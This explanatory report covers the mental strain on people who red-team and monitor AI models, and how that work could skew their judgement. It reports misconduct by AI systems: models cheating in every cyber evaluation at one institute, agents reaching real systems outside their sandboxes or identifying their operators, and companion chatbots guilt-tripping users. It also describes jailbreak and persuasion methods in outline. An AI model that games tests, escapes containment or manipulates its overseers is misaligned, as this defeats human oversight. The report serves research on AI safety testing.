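# Staffing high-risk AI tests: the psychological burden on human testers, and how they are selected and supported

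## Who tests restricted models, and what the work consists of

AI companies and governments test powerful AI models before the public can use them. Machines do much of this testing, and people do the rest. They question a model, provoke it, watch what it does when it can act on a computer, and judge how dangerous the result is. A tester may spend the day on a recipe for a biological weapon, racist abuse that a model wrote at the tester's request, or the log of a program that spent hours breaking into a network. Research on how this work affects testers has only recently begun. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) observed in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, a workshop proposal co-written by OpenAI and Microsoft staff, that few researchers, if any, had investigated the practice itself, and that non-disclosure agreements often keep it secret.

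Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its adversary. The US government made it a formal practice in military planning during the Cold War, and computer security specialists later adopted the term. With language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it usually means trying to draw out harmful answers or actions. Red teams concentrate on high-capability models, those that the developer or an evaluator treats as able to do serious harm, for example in hacking or biology. Anthropic announced one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 but kept it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May.

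Containment means the technical and organisational limits on what a model under test can reach and on who can reach the model. The standard technical limit is a sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, describes it as an isolated environment where the model's code runs with limited access to external systems. The organisational limits include access lists, security clearances and the confidentiality agreements that Zhang and colleagues complain about. An operator is a person who talks to, instructs or watches a model under such limits.

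A model can sometimes work out who is operating it, even from inside a sandbox. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an April 2026 experiment in which engineers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on their own research platform. Despite their countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred one human operator's identity, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

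### The people who do it

In-house red-teamers work for the company whose model they attack. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all have such teams. Government evaluators do similar work from outside these companies. The British institute is the largest government evaluator, with £360 million in public funding. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has much less money, roughly $10 million for this year. Several other countries have set up institutes too, among them Japan, Singapore, India, China, France, Canada and Australia.

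A computer scientist who gets a model to describe a pathogen often cannot tell whether the description would work, so evaluators bring in outside biologists, chemists or professional hackers. These experts typically get limited access to the model, limited technical information and limited time.

Contract workers write prompts (the instructions or questions given to a model) and grade the answers. Some are crowd workers, whom companies recruit online for short paid tasks. Anthropic has used crowd workers to try to make its systems produce harmful content. Zhang and colleagues expect the hazards of red teaming to vary with the labour arrangement, which seems right because an employee may have a team around them while a crowd worker may read the same text alone at home.

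Other testers watch agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by running programs, using tools and reacting to the results. These testers may hardly talk to the model. They set the task, follow the run, and then read the transcript, which is the record of what the model wrote and did.

"Conversational AI specialist" is a workable description of staff hired mainly for their skill in questioning and judging a model through dialogue, but it is not a settled job title, and elsewhere it often means a designer of customer-service chatbots. Britain's AI Security Institute does not use the term for its red team. It asks for research engineers and scientists in its *Expression of Interest*, a standing call for applicants. One member of the team studied mathematics and machine learning and once worked as a software engineer at Microsoft, according to *Alexandra Souly (Alex)*,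 a profile on the site of MATS, a research training programme. She now helps to test models before release and has also helped to build public test sets, so talking to models is only one part of a job like hers.

### The working cycle

Conversational red teaming runs in a loop. The operator first chooses a harm to look for. At the British institute, the main areas are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. A team at a company might look for sexist answers or for advice that endangers a user.

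Next, the operator takes on a role. Zhang and colleagues call this role "pseudo-adversarial" because the tester deliberately produces harmful output to make it rarer. The role can be as simple as a stranger asking a suspicious question, or it can be a character with a history and a motive that the operator maintains over a long exchange.

The tester then starts a conversation with the model. Models with good safeguards refuse a plain request, so the tester rephrases it, splits it up, changes the setting or comes back to it later. Changing only the form of a request can be enough. Academics in Italy got a model to give bomb-related instructions by asking in verse.

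When the model complies with a harmful request, the tester has to judge whether the answer is complete, correct, and useful to someone who means harm. A fluent recipe with an error that makes it fail is a different finding from one that works. Telling them apart takes subject expertise, and the tester has to read the material closely because skimming is not enough to judge how dangerous it is.

The tester then documents the failure so that someone else can reproduce and fix it. Zhang and colleagues included a small version of this work in their workshop, where groups sorted by expertise would provoke a popular chatbot into harmful behaviour and then write a one-page report. The exercise was modelled on the open-ended tasks that expert red-teamers receive. After reporting a failure, the tester starts again with another harm, another wording, or the same attack on a model that the developer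 has since repaired.

### The red team at the AI Security Institute

The Times reporter watched one such loop in a government building on Parliament Square in London. Four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it declined, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, until it produced a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step method. "We try really hard to get the answers out," said Xander Davies, the 25-year-old computer scientist who leads the team. The team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team passes its findings to the developers, who try to fix the weakness and report back.

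Those four people are not necessarily the whole red team. The newspaper put the entire institute at roughly 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, but did not count the red-teamers separately. On its website, the AI Security Institute claims more than 100 technical staff. Its red team has three groups, and only some of their work resembles the anthrax session. The misuse group attacks the safeguards that should stop a model from helping criminals, and builds automated tools to do so. The alignment group looks for models that deceive, sabotage research or try to copy themselves out of their developer's control. A third group, called control, tests the monitoring and other barriers that companies put around models in case a model misbehaves.

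The pace is fast. The institute, the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Testing may have begun before the announcement, because the institute often receives models before release.

That early access became uncertain in September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited a Politico report that the White House had asked the two companies not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Separately, Anthropic had not given any organisation outside the United States its Mythos 5.1 model.

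The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported in October, citing the Telegraph, that the US had reversed the request. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He did not name them all, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 is among them.

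By December the institute had published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI said the testers had used a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. So the institute again sees at least some new models early. This access still depends on voluntary agreements, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that no law lets the institute compel a company to share anything.

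### What machines do and what people still do

Software now does much of the bulk work in the loop, starting with writing prompts. In the anthrax session, people picked the target and made the first request, and software supplied the thousands of variations. In February 2026 the institute described an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards on many different requests.

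Software also does much of the first reading of test transcripts. CAISI, the American body, found that it ran too many models and tests for people to check every transcript for cheating, so it built a system in which language models review them. The case study *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covered 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long.

People still have to tell the software what to look for. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a 2026 keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a method in which experts first agree on what the test should show, what counts as success and which milestones matter. Programs then scan the transcript and pick out the decisive moments for the experts to read, with links back to the original text.

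Faculty, a British AI company, has a comparable tool for conversations. The tool generates many exchanges from one opening, scores them and lets a reviewer sort them by score. The reviewer can take over any exchange at any point and continue it by hand. Faculty's *Beyond manual red teaming* includes a controlled comparison with seven biology experts from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but Faculty is describing its own product and advises caution about numbers from so small a group.

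Such tools reduce how much a human reviewer has to read, but it is unclear whether they reduce the psychological burden. A tool that ranks conversations by how harmful they look will tend to put the worst ones at the top of the reviewer's queue, so the reviewer might read less but find a larger share of it disturbing. This is an inference from how the tools work, and nobody in these accounts measured it.

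People are also still needed because scores can mislead. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a pass mark alone does not show how a model passed. The institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* argues more generally for reading transcripts because they can show why an agent succeeded or failed, while the score shows only how often.

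Testers' work can involve little conversation with the model, as the institute's hardest hacking test shows. The test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional research company. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that staff spent five months designing, building and securing it, and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it without human help in just over five hours, the first time staff used the test. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the operators had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, so they were working with a version that ordinary customers do not get. They had also kept the internet off. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a mistake in the set-up let the models start further inside the simulated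 network than the researchers intended.

In other tests in 2026, models reached real systems outside their test environments. The experts in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* blamed preventable human mistakes in building those environments, so staff had more at stake.

### Three conditions that are easy to confuse

Discussions of this work often confuse three terms. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a psychiatric diagnosis. It requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, followed by more than a month of symptoms that cause distress or disrupt ordinary life, such as intrusive memories, avoidance, changes in mood and thinking, and constant alertness. Under the American diagnostic manual, repeated exposure to the details of such events through a screen counts only if it is part of the person's work. A clinician has to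 make the diagnosis, so a high questionnaire score is not enough.

Secondary traumatic stress is a set of trauma symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering or to records of it. Therapists and investigators can develop it without being in danger themselves. The symptoms resemble those of PTSD, but the term comes from research on the helping professions and is not a separate diagnosis in the DSM, the American diagnostic manual. The term only partly fits AI testing, because a cruel scene a model invents may have no real victim.

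Burnout comes from chronic stress at work. It involves exhaustion, detachment from the job and a sense of being ineffective, and the World Health Organization classes it as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. An engineer who builds simulated networks to meet a release date could burn out without seeing any disturbing content, while a contract worker who grades abusive content for a few hours a week might develop trauma symptoms but not burnout.

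Zhang and colleagues cite research in which repeated exposure to harmful content psychologically harmed crowd workers and content moderators. Red-teamers read similar material but also help create it, and those studies did not measure any added effect of creating it.

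## Theories of how the work could harm testers or sway their judgement

Psychologists have more than one account of how disturbing material causes harm, and whether creating it is worse than reading it depends on how the harm comes about. At least five mechanisms could affect people who test AI: repeated exposure, playing the aggressor, attachment to the model, responsibility without control, and long hours of watching for something rare. Some of these would make testers ill, while others would spoil the results without making testers feel unwell, by leading them to grade a dangerous model too leniently or miss the moment when it misbehaves.

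Researchers developed nearly all of this theory for other groups, such as soldiers, actors and office workers. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) apply parts of it to red-teamers, but they rely on comparisons with similar jobs rather than new data from testers. The rest of the theory can be applied to testers only by inference.

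### Repeated exposure

The simplest theory is that each exposure to disturbing material does a little damage and the damage adds up, as with radiation. Pendse and colleagues take the comparison from conflict photographers, who learn to monitor their own reactions the way a radiology worker checks a dosimeter.

After a tester reads a cruel or frightening output, it comes back later as an unwanted memory, with some of the original disgust or alarm. If the next batch arrives before that reaction has faded, the reactions build up, and the tester starts to sleep badly or to avoid reminders of the work. The amount of exposure is a particular concern for red teams, which, as Gillespie and colleagues point out, succeed by uncovering more and more harmful content.

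If the harm comes from exposure to disturbing material, testers who read more of it, or worse material, should have more symptoms than colleagues who read less, and should improve when the amount falls. Who wrote the prompts should make no difference. Hours at the screen are a crude measure of exposure. Content moderators have found video much harder to bear with the sound on, so an hour of voice testing may be more harmful than an hour of text testing.

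By contrast, an older psychological account of trauma, emotional-processing theory, holds that the distress attached to a memory normally weakens as the person goes back over it, and persists when the person avoids it. *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* (Litz, Stein and colleagues, 2009) reviews this theory along with several rivals. If the theory is right, a tester who reads the hundredth abusive message calmly may have adapted. But the tester may also have gone numb, which is a symptom of PTSD. Distress scores could fall in either case, so a researcher would also have to ask about sleep, family life and whether the tester still reacts to cruelty outside work. A numb tester may also underrate how disturbing a member of the public would find an answer.

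Preparation also complicates the count. Litz and colleagues cite research in which exposure to human remains was one of the most consistent predictors of long-term distress among people who were not used to it or prepared for it. Someone reading an agent's log may be less prepared for abusive content than a red-teamer who has just asked for it.

If testers with more exposure did not have more symptoms, that would count against the theory that exposure causes harm, but only if the researchers had also followed the testers who quit. When those who suffer most leave, the veterans who remain can look the healthiest despite having the most lifetime exposure.

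### Playing the aggressor

Pendse and colleagues call the red-teamer's working cycle interactional labour, because the tester helps create the disturbing material by playing a part in the dialogue. Gillespie and colleagues describe how the tester takes on the persona of a harasser, trafficker or terrorist, sometimes after researching how such people talk, and then invents that person's plan for getting past the safeguards. Pendse and colleagues think this active part carries its own risks, and they cite studies linking the act of killing to trauma symptoms in soldiers and slaughterhouse workers.

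One way that taking part may harm testers is through moral injury, which means lasting guilt or shame after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. In the model that Litz and colleagues proposed for veterans, it begins when someone notices a sharp conflict between what they did and what they think is right. What follows depends on how they explain the act to themselves. Someone who blames extraordinary circumstances at one particular time can still see themselves as an otherwise decent person, but someone who blames a permanent flaw in their character feels shame and hides what happened. Friends and colleagues then have no chance to tell them that they are still acceptable, and they become surer over time that nobody could forgive them.

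A red-teamer might write convincing racist abuse. The mild explanation is that the task called for it, and the harsh one is that only a nasty person could have thought of it. Red-teamers' own humour tends towards the harsh explanation. Gillespie and colleagues quote one who proposed the motto "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Confidentiality agreements could make things worse by giving the tester a reason to keep quiet, although Pendse and colleagues suggest that these agreements may not cover feelings.

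If the moral injury model is right, people who write harmful prompts should suffer more than people who only grade the answers. Symptoms may also appear only after a tester leaves a team where everyone regarded the work as normal, just as some veterans struggle only after they leave the military. The model also suggests which symptoms to expect. In the studies of veterans that Litz and colleagues reviewed, exposure to atrocities was associated with intrusive memories and avoidance but not with constant alertness, which they attribute to fear for one's own life. Yet Pendse and colleagues list hypervigilance among the symptoms of red-teamers. If better data confirm this, moral injury cannot be the whole explanation.

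The evidence for the theory is also weak. Litz (2025), in *Moral injury*, counted 2,569 publications since 2009 with the term in the title, of which only 331 were peer-reviewed empirical studies, and called the science immature. The most widely used questionnaire mixes questions about what happened with questions about how much it troubled the person, so some of the correlation between exposure and distress comes from the questionnaire itself. Litz also reserves "moral injury" for a rare and disabling problem and places moral distress and the much milder moral frustration below it, so a tester who only feels grubby after work would belong at the mild end.

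Self-discrepancy theory explains the discomfort without assuming a grave moral violation. In *Self-Discrepancy*, Higgins (1987) distinguished three versions of the self. The actual self is the set of traits you think you have, the ideal self is the set that you or someone close to you hopes you will have, and the ought self is the set that you or they think you have a duty to have. Falling short of your own ideal brings disappointment, while falling short of your own sense of duty brings guilt and self-contempt. Falling short of other people's hopes brings shame, and falling short of what they think is your duty brings fear of punishment. Pendse and colleagues mention persistent guilt in red-teamers, which would point to the ought self more than the ideal self.

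Higgins measures a gap by comparing the traits a person lists for two of these selves and subtracting the number of matches from the number of mismatches. In this theory, a larger gap causes worse discomfort when something brings it to mind, which recent or frequent reminders make more likely. A red-teamer who writes as a bigot every morning is reminded of the gap daily. But the work could also make testers feel closer to their ideal self, if that ideal is someone who protects the public. Employers or researchers could check by asking testers to list their traits before they start and again six months later. If guilt rose while the gap stayed the same, some other mechanism would have to explain it.

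The experience of actors suggests another explanation, that a role can keep affecting performers after they stop playing it. Pendse and colleagues cite reports of actors who had nightmares about their characters' traumas, and of performers who played depressed or cancer patients for medical trainees and then developed similar symptoms in daily life. *Persona-mediated dissociation*, a paper on sex workers that also reviews research on performers, attributes such effects to a failure to step out of the role rather than to acting itself. According to *Oxytocin predicts positive affect gains in a role-play interaction*, actors carry pleasant feelings into daily life as well as unpleasant ones, and researchers have not studied the process thoroughly.

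Laboratory psychology suggests a possible route, in which imagining another person changes how testers see themselves. *Simulating Other People Changes the Self*, by Meyer, Zhao and Tamir, proposes that people draw on their self-knowledge when they imagine someone else's mind, and that the two can then blend. *Simulation induces durable, extensive changes to self-knowledge* (Rubin-McGregor, Zhao and Tamir, 2021) reports six studies in which participants rated themselves and then imagined another person, after which their self-knowledge moved towards the person imagined. It is unclear how much this matters outside the laboratory. Young, writing about the original experiments for the British Psychological Society, noted that the researchers had checked for the change only a day later and did not know whether it affected behaviour.

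The shift is larger when the imagined person resembles the one imagining them, according to *Simulation requires activation of self-knowledge to change self-concept*. This weakens the case that playing a violent extremist harms testers, since most do not resemble one, but strengthens the case that drawing on their own lives does. In *Capturing and cultivating the simulated patient/participant (SP) experience*, a performer who works in medical training recalls doing a bad-news scene about 28 times without finding it taxing, because it drew on nothing personal. A red-teamer quoted by Pendse and colleagues recommends the reverse, because the results are more interesting "if you use your own experience to attack the system". Using personal experience may therefore improve the results while putting the tester's wellbeing at risk.

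Carry-over and moral injury give different predictions when the tester plays a victim. Gillespie and colleagues give the example of posing as a user with a history of eating disorders who wants diet advice. Carry-over gives reason to expect harm, especially in a tester who once had such a disorder, but moral injury does not, because playing this role isn't wrongdoing.

### The objection that nobody gets hurt

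One objection is that testers have no reason to be troubled by abusing a model, because they know it is software and that their abuse reaches no one. Moral injury theory gives this objection some support. *Towards an Extended Cognitive Model of Moral Injury* counts an event as potentially injurious only if the stakes are high, and insulting a chatbot while playing a role hardly qualifies. The test may even prevent real abuse.

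The theoretical reply is that the damage comes from what people conclude about themselves. *Cognitive therapy for moral injury in post-traumatic stress disorder* attributes the disorder to excessively negative judgements, such as "I'm disgusting", and not to the event alone. A tester can reach that judgement about an act with no victim, because it concerns what the tester was able to imagine. Pendse and colleagues add that people can show real stress when they harm a figure they know to be unreal, as participants did in a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Sometimes the danger is also real, because a tester may get a working weapon recipe out of a model or miss a flaw that then reaches the public.

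This reply shows only that harm is possible, not that it is common. If the harm comes from how testers judge themselves, knowing that their words hurt nobody is a very good reason to judge themselves mildly, and presumably most do. Harm would then be most likely in a minority of testers, especially those prone to shame, the personal risk factor with the most support in Litz and colleagues' review. But the objection that nobody is hurt does little to weaken the theories of repeated exposure and role carry-over, since neither requires a victim, just as people can lose sleep over a film in which nobody was really hurt.

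### Attachment and persuasion

A tester who spends days talking to a model may come to trust it, like it or feel sorry for it. The model writes fluently in the first person, refers back to the tester's earlier messages and is usually polite, and people tend to respond socially to these cues even when they know better. Over a long exchange, the tester develops something like a shared history with the model and starts to give it the benefit of the doubt. A tester who trusts the model checks fewer of its claims. One who likes it may read an ambiguous answer as innocent, and one who pities it may not want to push further. A convincing enough explanation from the model of what it did can also sway a tester who has no fondness for it. Early writing on confining AI treated the human operator as a possible weak point.

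A tester's judgement could be affected in these ways without any distress. Someone who enjoyed the week and passed every wellbeing questionnaire could still hand in a bad assessment, and an employer who looked only for symptoms of distress would miss the problem.

If attachment to a model makes testers more lenient, their leniency should grow with the length of the conversation, and a tester who talked with the model should be more lenient than someone who only reads the transcript. The effect should be minimal when testers read the log of an agent that never addressed them. Disagreement between the tester and the reader would not prove bias, because the tester may have understood the model better. To see which of them was wrong, researchers would need models with flaws they had planted themselves. If both missed the same flaws at the same rate, however long the conversation, attachment would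 have little effect on their judgement.

Pity also weakens the objection that the abuse hurts nobody. A tester who has come to suspect that the model can suffer no longer fully believes that objection, whether or not the suspicion is correct.

### Responsibility without control

The American researcher Robert Karasek proposed the demand-control model in 1979 to explain why some hard jobs wear people out and others do not. Demands include workload, time pressure and conflicting instructions. Control, which Karasek called decision latitude, means having a say in the work and room to use one's skills. A demanding job with high control is "active" and can be stimulating. If control is low, the job is "high-strain". The demands prepare a person to act but the lack of control stops them, and the unrelieved tension can turn into exhaustion or depression over time.

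A simple form of the model is strain = a × demands − b × control − c × demands × control, where a, b and c are the strengths of each effect. If c is zero, extra control helps every worker by the same amount. If c is greater than zero, control also weakens the effect of demands, so it helps most where demands are highest. Researchers have long argued over which version is right. Employers could use the answer to decide whether to give more control to the whole team or first to the people testing the most alarming models.

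The demand-control model fits testers awkwardly. Red-teamers often choose which harm to test, how to word their prompts and when to give up, so they have plenty of control in the ordinary sense. But most testers cannot decide whether the company releases the AI system. A standard questionnaire might therefore class the job as active even while the tester is losing sleep over a launch date. Applying the demand-control model here means treating fear of what an AI system may do as a demand and a say over its release as a kind of control, which stretches both terms.

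Gillespie and colleagues describe more ordinary losses of control, though they do not use Karasek's model. Employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request, and confidentiality agreements can keep them from raising concerns in public. Pendse and colleagues add that the possible harms are endless, so testers can feel that their work makes little difference.

If low control causes strain, the strain should be worst among testers who think a model is dangerous but have no say over it, and it should peak around release decisions rather than after days of viewing disturbing content. If testers who can block a release were just as strained as those who can't, the more likely cause would be responsibility rather than low control.

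Releasing an AI system against a tester's advice could also cause the tester moral injury. Litz distinguishes the shame that follows one's own wrongdoing from the anger and loss of faith in others that follow betrayal. Examples of betrayal include a leader letting people down when their safety is at risk, or making them cover up grave mistakes. *Moral injury research at a crossroads* observes that the 2009 model of moral injury shifted attention from social relationships to the individual's inner state. When an employer doesn't act on a tester's warning, the relationship between them seems more important to examine.

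### Watching for rare events

Testers who oversee agents may watch hours of routine commands, of which perhaps one matters. Their attention slips, and psychologists disagree about why. Some think watching is hard work that uses up mental resources, while others think monotony lets the mind wander. Either way, testers miss more as the session goes on, and they may be worn out by the end even if nothing happened.

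A tester who expects misbehaviour to be rare can miss it even when fully alert. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a faint signal from noise, explains why. Let p be the share of log entries that record misbehaviour. An ideal tester flags an entry when the evidence is more than β times as likely under misbehaviour as under innocent activity, where β = (1 − p)/p × (harm of a false alarm ÷ harm of a miss). Suppose a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm. If one entry in ten is bad, β is 0.09 and the tester should flag almost anything odd. If one entry in a thousand is bad, β is about 10 and the same tester should let mildly odd entries pass, including some that record real misbehaviour.

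Misses caused by tiredness or wandering attention should cluster late in a shift and become rarer after a break. Misses caused by the tester's expectations should instead depend on how many bad entries the tester has seen lately, whatever the hour. If the tester missed just as many in the first ten minutes, and breaks made no difference, long watching would not be the cause, and the tester might simply not know what to look for. Shorter shifts help a tired tester, but an alert tester's expectations would change only if bad entries became more frequent, and a supervisor could plant some. Both problems should shrink when the tester can read the log afterwards and stop at will.

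### One week of testing, five explanations

A tester at an AI company might have the following week. On Monday and Tuesday, she plays an online bigot, gets the model to write 60 abusive messages about her own ethnic group, and grades each one. On Wednesday, she talks to the model for six hours about an odd result in an earlier test and decides its explanation is honest. On Thursday, she watches an agent for seven hours and misses a forbidden action in the sixth. On Friday, she advises against releasing the model, and her manager releases it. She sleeps badly all weekend.

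If reading the 60 messages caused the harm, the remedy is less exposure, through either fewer messages or software that grades the clear cases. Halving the number may not help much if the cause was playing the bigot. In that case she needs de-roling, an actor's routine for leaving a character behind before going home. Comparing her with a colleague who graded the same 60 messages but wrote no prompts would help to separate the two causes. Exposure would look like the cause if he slept badly too. The role would look like the cause if only she did, though the comparison would be fair only if the messages insulted his ethnic group as well as hers.

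Her verdict on Wednesday may be sound, or six hours of pleasant conversation may have made a weak explanation seem convincing. A second judge who has never talked to the model would guard against that kind of attachment. Her miss on Thursday came late in a long session, so shorter shifts might help. If what happened on Friday keeps her awake, she needs more authority, perhaps the power to hold up a release until someone answers her report in writing.

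These remedies can conflict. Having a second person judge Monday's messages exposes that person to the abuse too. Giving her more authority is the riskiest remedy, because it adds responsibility along with control. If she could have stopped the release but didn't, and the model later does harm, she would blame herself for letting it through instead of blaming others for ignoring her. In Litz's terms, she would then have the symptoms of shame rather than those of betrayed trust.

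## Experiments on simulated harm, long chatbot use, persuasion and monitoring

Laboratory experiments can separate some of the possible causes of a tester's distress. Researchers have tested whether people feel stress when they hurt a figure they know to be artificial, whether weeks of conversation make people dependent on a chatbot, how far a chatbot can change someone's mind, and how soon people start to miss rare events. None of the trials reported here enrolled operators of contained models. The participants were mostly students, programmers and members of the public, so anything these trials suggest about testers is an inference.

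### Giving electric shocks to a virtual woman

Stanley Milgram's volunteers at Yale in the 1960s believed they were giving increasingly strong electric shocks to a stranger, the "learner", each time he got a memory question wrong. The learner was working with the experimenter and received no shocks. In one version, 65% of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts despite his screams. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions with 740 volunteers and found that 43.6% reached 450 volts. Closeness between the volunteer and the learner was among the factors that affected this rate.

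Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, repeated Milgram's experiment without the deception. Their 34 participants, staff and students at University College London, all knew that the learner was a computer-generated woman. They sat in a small virtual-reality room whose walls and floor served as screens, read out word puzzles, and pressed a shock button after each of her 20 mistakes. Twenty-three participants could see and hear her. She complained more as the voltage rose, shouted that she wanted to stop, then slumped forward and went silent. The other 11 saw her for only a few seconds at the start, after which her answers appeared as text and she never complained.

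Six of the 23 participants who could see her stopped early, and 12, including those six, said afterwards that they had wanted to. In the text group, nobody stopped and only 1 of the 11 had wanted to. Skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so tracks arousal, was higher in the group that could see her, mainly at the later shocks, when she was most upset. Average heart rate in that group rose from 70 beats a minute at rest to 78 by the end. In the text group, it rose only at first.

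Near the end, the learner stared ahead and did not answer, which counted as a mistake under the rules. Participants who could see her had no rational reason to wait, since nobody was there to answer, but they waited a median of 23 seconds before declaring her wrong, compared with 7 seconds in the text group. Eight of those who could see her read the question out again.

A red-teamer at a chat window most resembles someone in the text group, but that group's results offer only limited reassurance. The other group both saw the woman and faced her protests, while the text group did neither, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. A model under attack may well write that it wants the conversation to stop, and Slater and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know what effect written protests would have had. Very slight cues may be enough for some people. In a pilot with three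 participants, one thought he saw discomfort in a learner whom the researchers had programmed to show none. The groups were also small, and the researchers describe the assignment to them as arbitrary, which does not mean it was random.

The experiment is evidence that abusing software can upset people who know it is software. Some participants had to keep reminding themselves that nothing was really happening. It is much weaker evidence that testing AI does lasting harm. The shocks took about ten minutes, and the researchers measured stress at the time, not guilt or sleep weeks later. Testers repeat the experience for months, which could weaken or strengthen their reaction. They know why they are doing it, and many have colleagues to talk to, which may help. But red-teamers have to think up the cruelty themselves, while the participants only had to turn a dial and press a button. The results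 probably apply best to people who test voice models or animated characters, and least well to those who test by typing.

### Weeks of conversation with a chatbot

In the largest of the trials of sustained use, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to OpenAI's own ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being without it) and problematic use, which means compulsive use that harms the rest of someone's life.

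On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but they also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group that stayed away from chatbots, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as holidays or the season. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, socialised less and had more problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. The association was largest for dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10 on a five-point scale, against 0.03 for loneliness on a four-point scale. But participants chose how far to exceed the five-minute minimum, so people who were already becoming lonelier may have talked more. Dependence was also low, averaging 1.45 out of 5 after the first week.

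The March 2025 version of the paper also reports that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same time talking, but that this advantage disappeared with heavy use. The comparison is less secure than the random assignment suggests, because voice users talked for longer (about six minutes a day with the engaging voice, against just over four by text), so matching people on time spent undoes some of the randomisation. In the same version, heavy use was associated with a larger rise in dependence among people assigned impersonal topics than among those who could choose their own. This result is more relevant to testers, whose conversations are mostly about something other than themselves.

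A later trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), added the missing comparison group. For three weeks, participants either chatted with Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend, or did a control activity. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial, with 183 participants and word games as the control. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. Some apparent attachment to a chatbot may therefore be an ordinary habit formed by daily screen use.

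Knowing that the other party is a machine, as testers always do, also seems to limit closeness. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials in which 492 people held text conversations designed to build closeness. In the emotionally engaging conversations, the AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human.

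Conversation may be tiring whether the partner is a person or a chatbot. Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues (2026) presented a randomised study of 297 people as a conference poster. Talking to a person relieved loneliness more than talking to a chatbot did, but both lowered heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats. Slater and colleagues had treated a fall in this measure, together with a faster heart rate, as a sign of stress.

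These trials are a poor guide to attachment in testers, mainly because participants used the chatbots so little. At 5.3 minutes a day, the average participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial talked to ChatGPT for about two and a half hours over the month. The tester in the earlier example talked to her model for six hours on Wednesday alone. The trials also measured loneliness and dependence, not whether people judged the chatbot too leniently. Testers may be at lower risk of dependence than the heaviest users in the trial, because they talk to models for pay and many have human colleagues.

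A chatbot can also influence people who have had little time to become attached. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) audited six companion apps and found that five answered a user's goodbye with tactics such as appeals to guilt. In its experiments, people tried to leave after talking to a companion for 15 minutes, and manipulative replies kept them talking longer. A tester who closes a session despite pleas to stay is in a similar position, although the tester can stop when the workday ends.

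### Persuasion, expertise and warnings

The AI Security Institute has run large experiments on whether chatbots can change people's minds. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults. Most discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular view. Participants rated their agreement with that view from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

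The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 points, more than models that were probably much larger. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it wrote. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Facts and evidence worked better than storytelling or moral appeals. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

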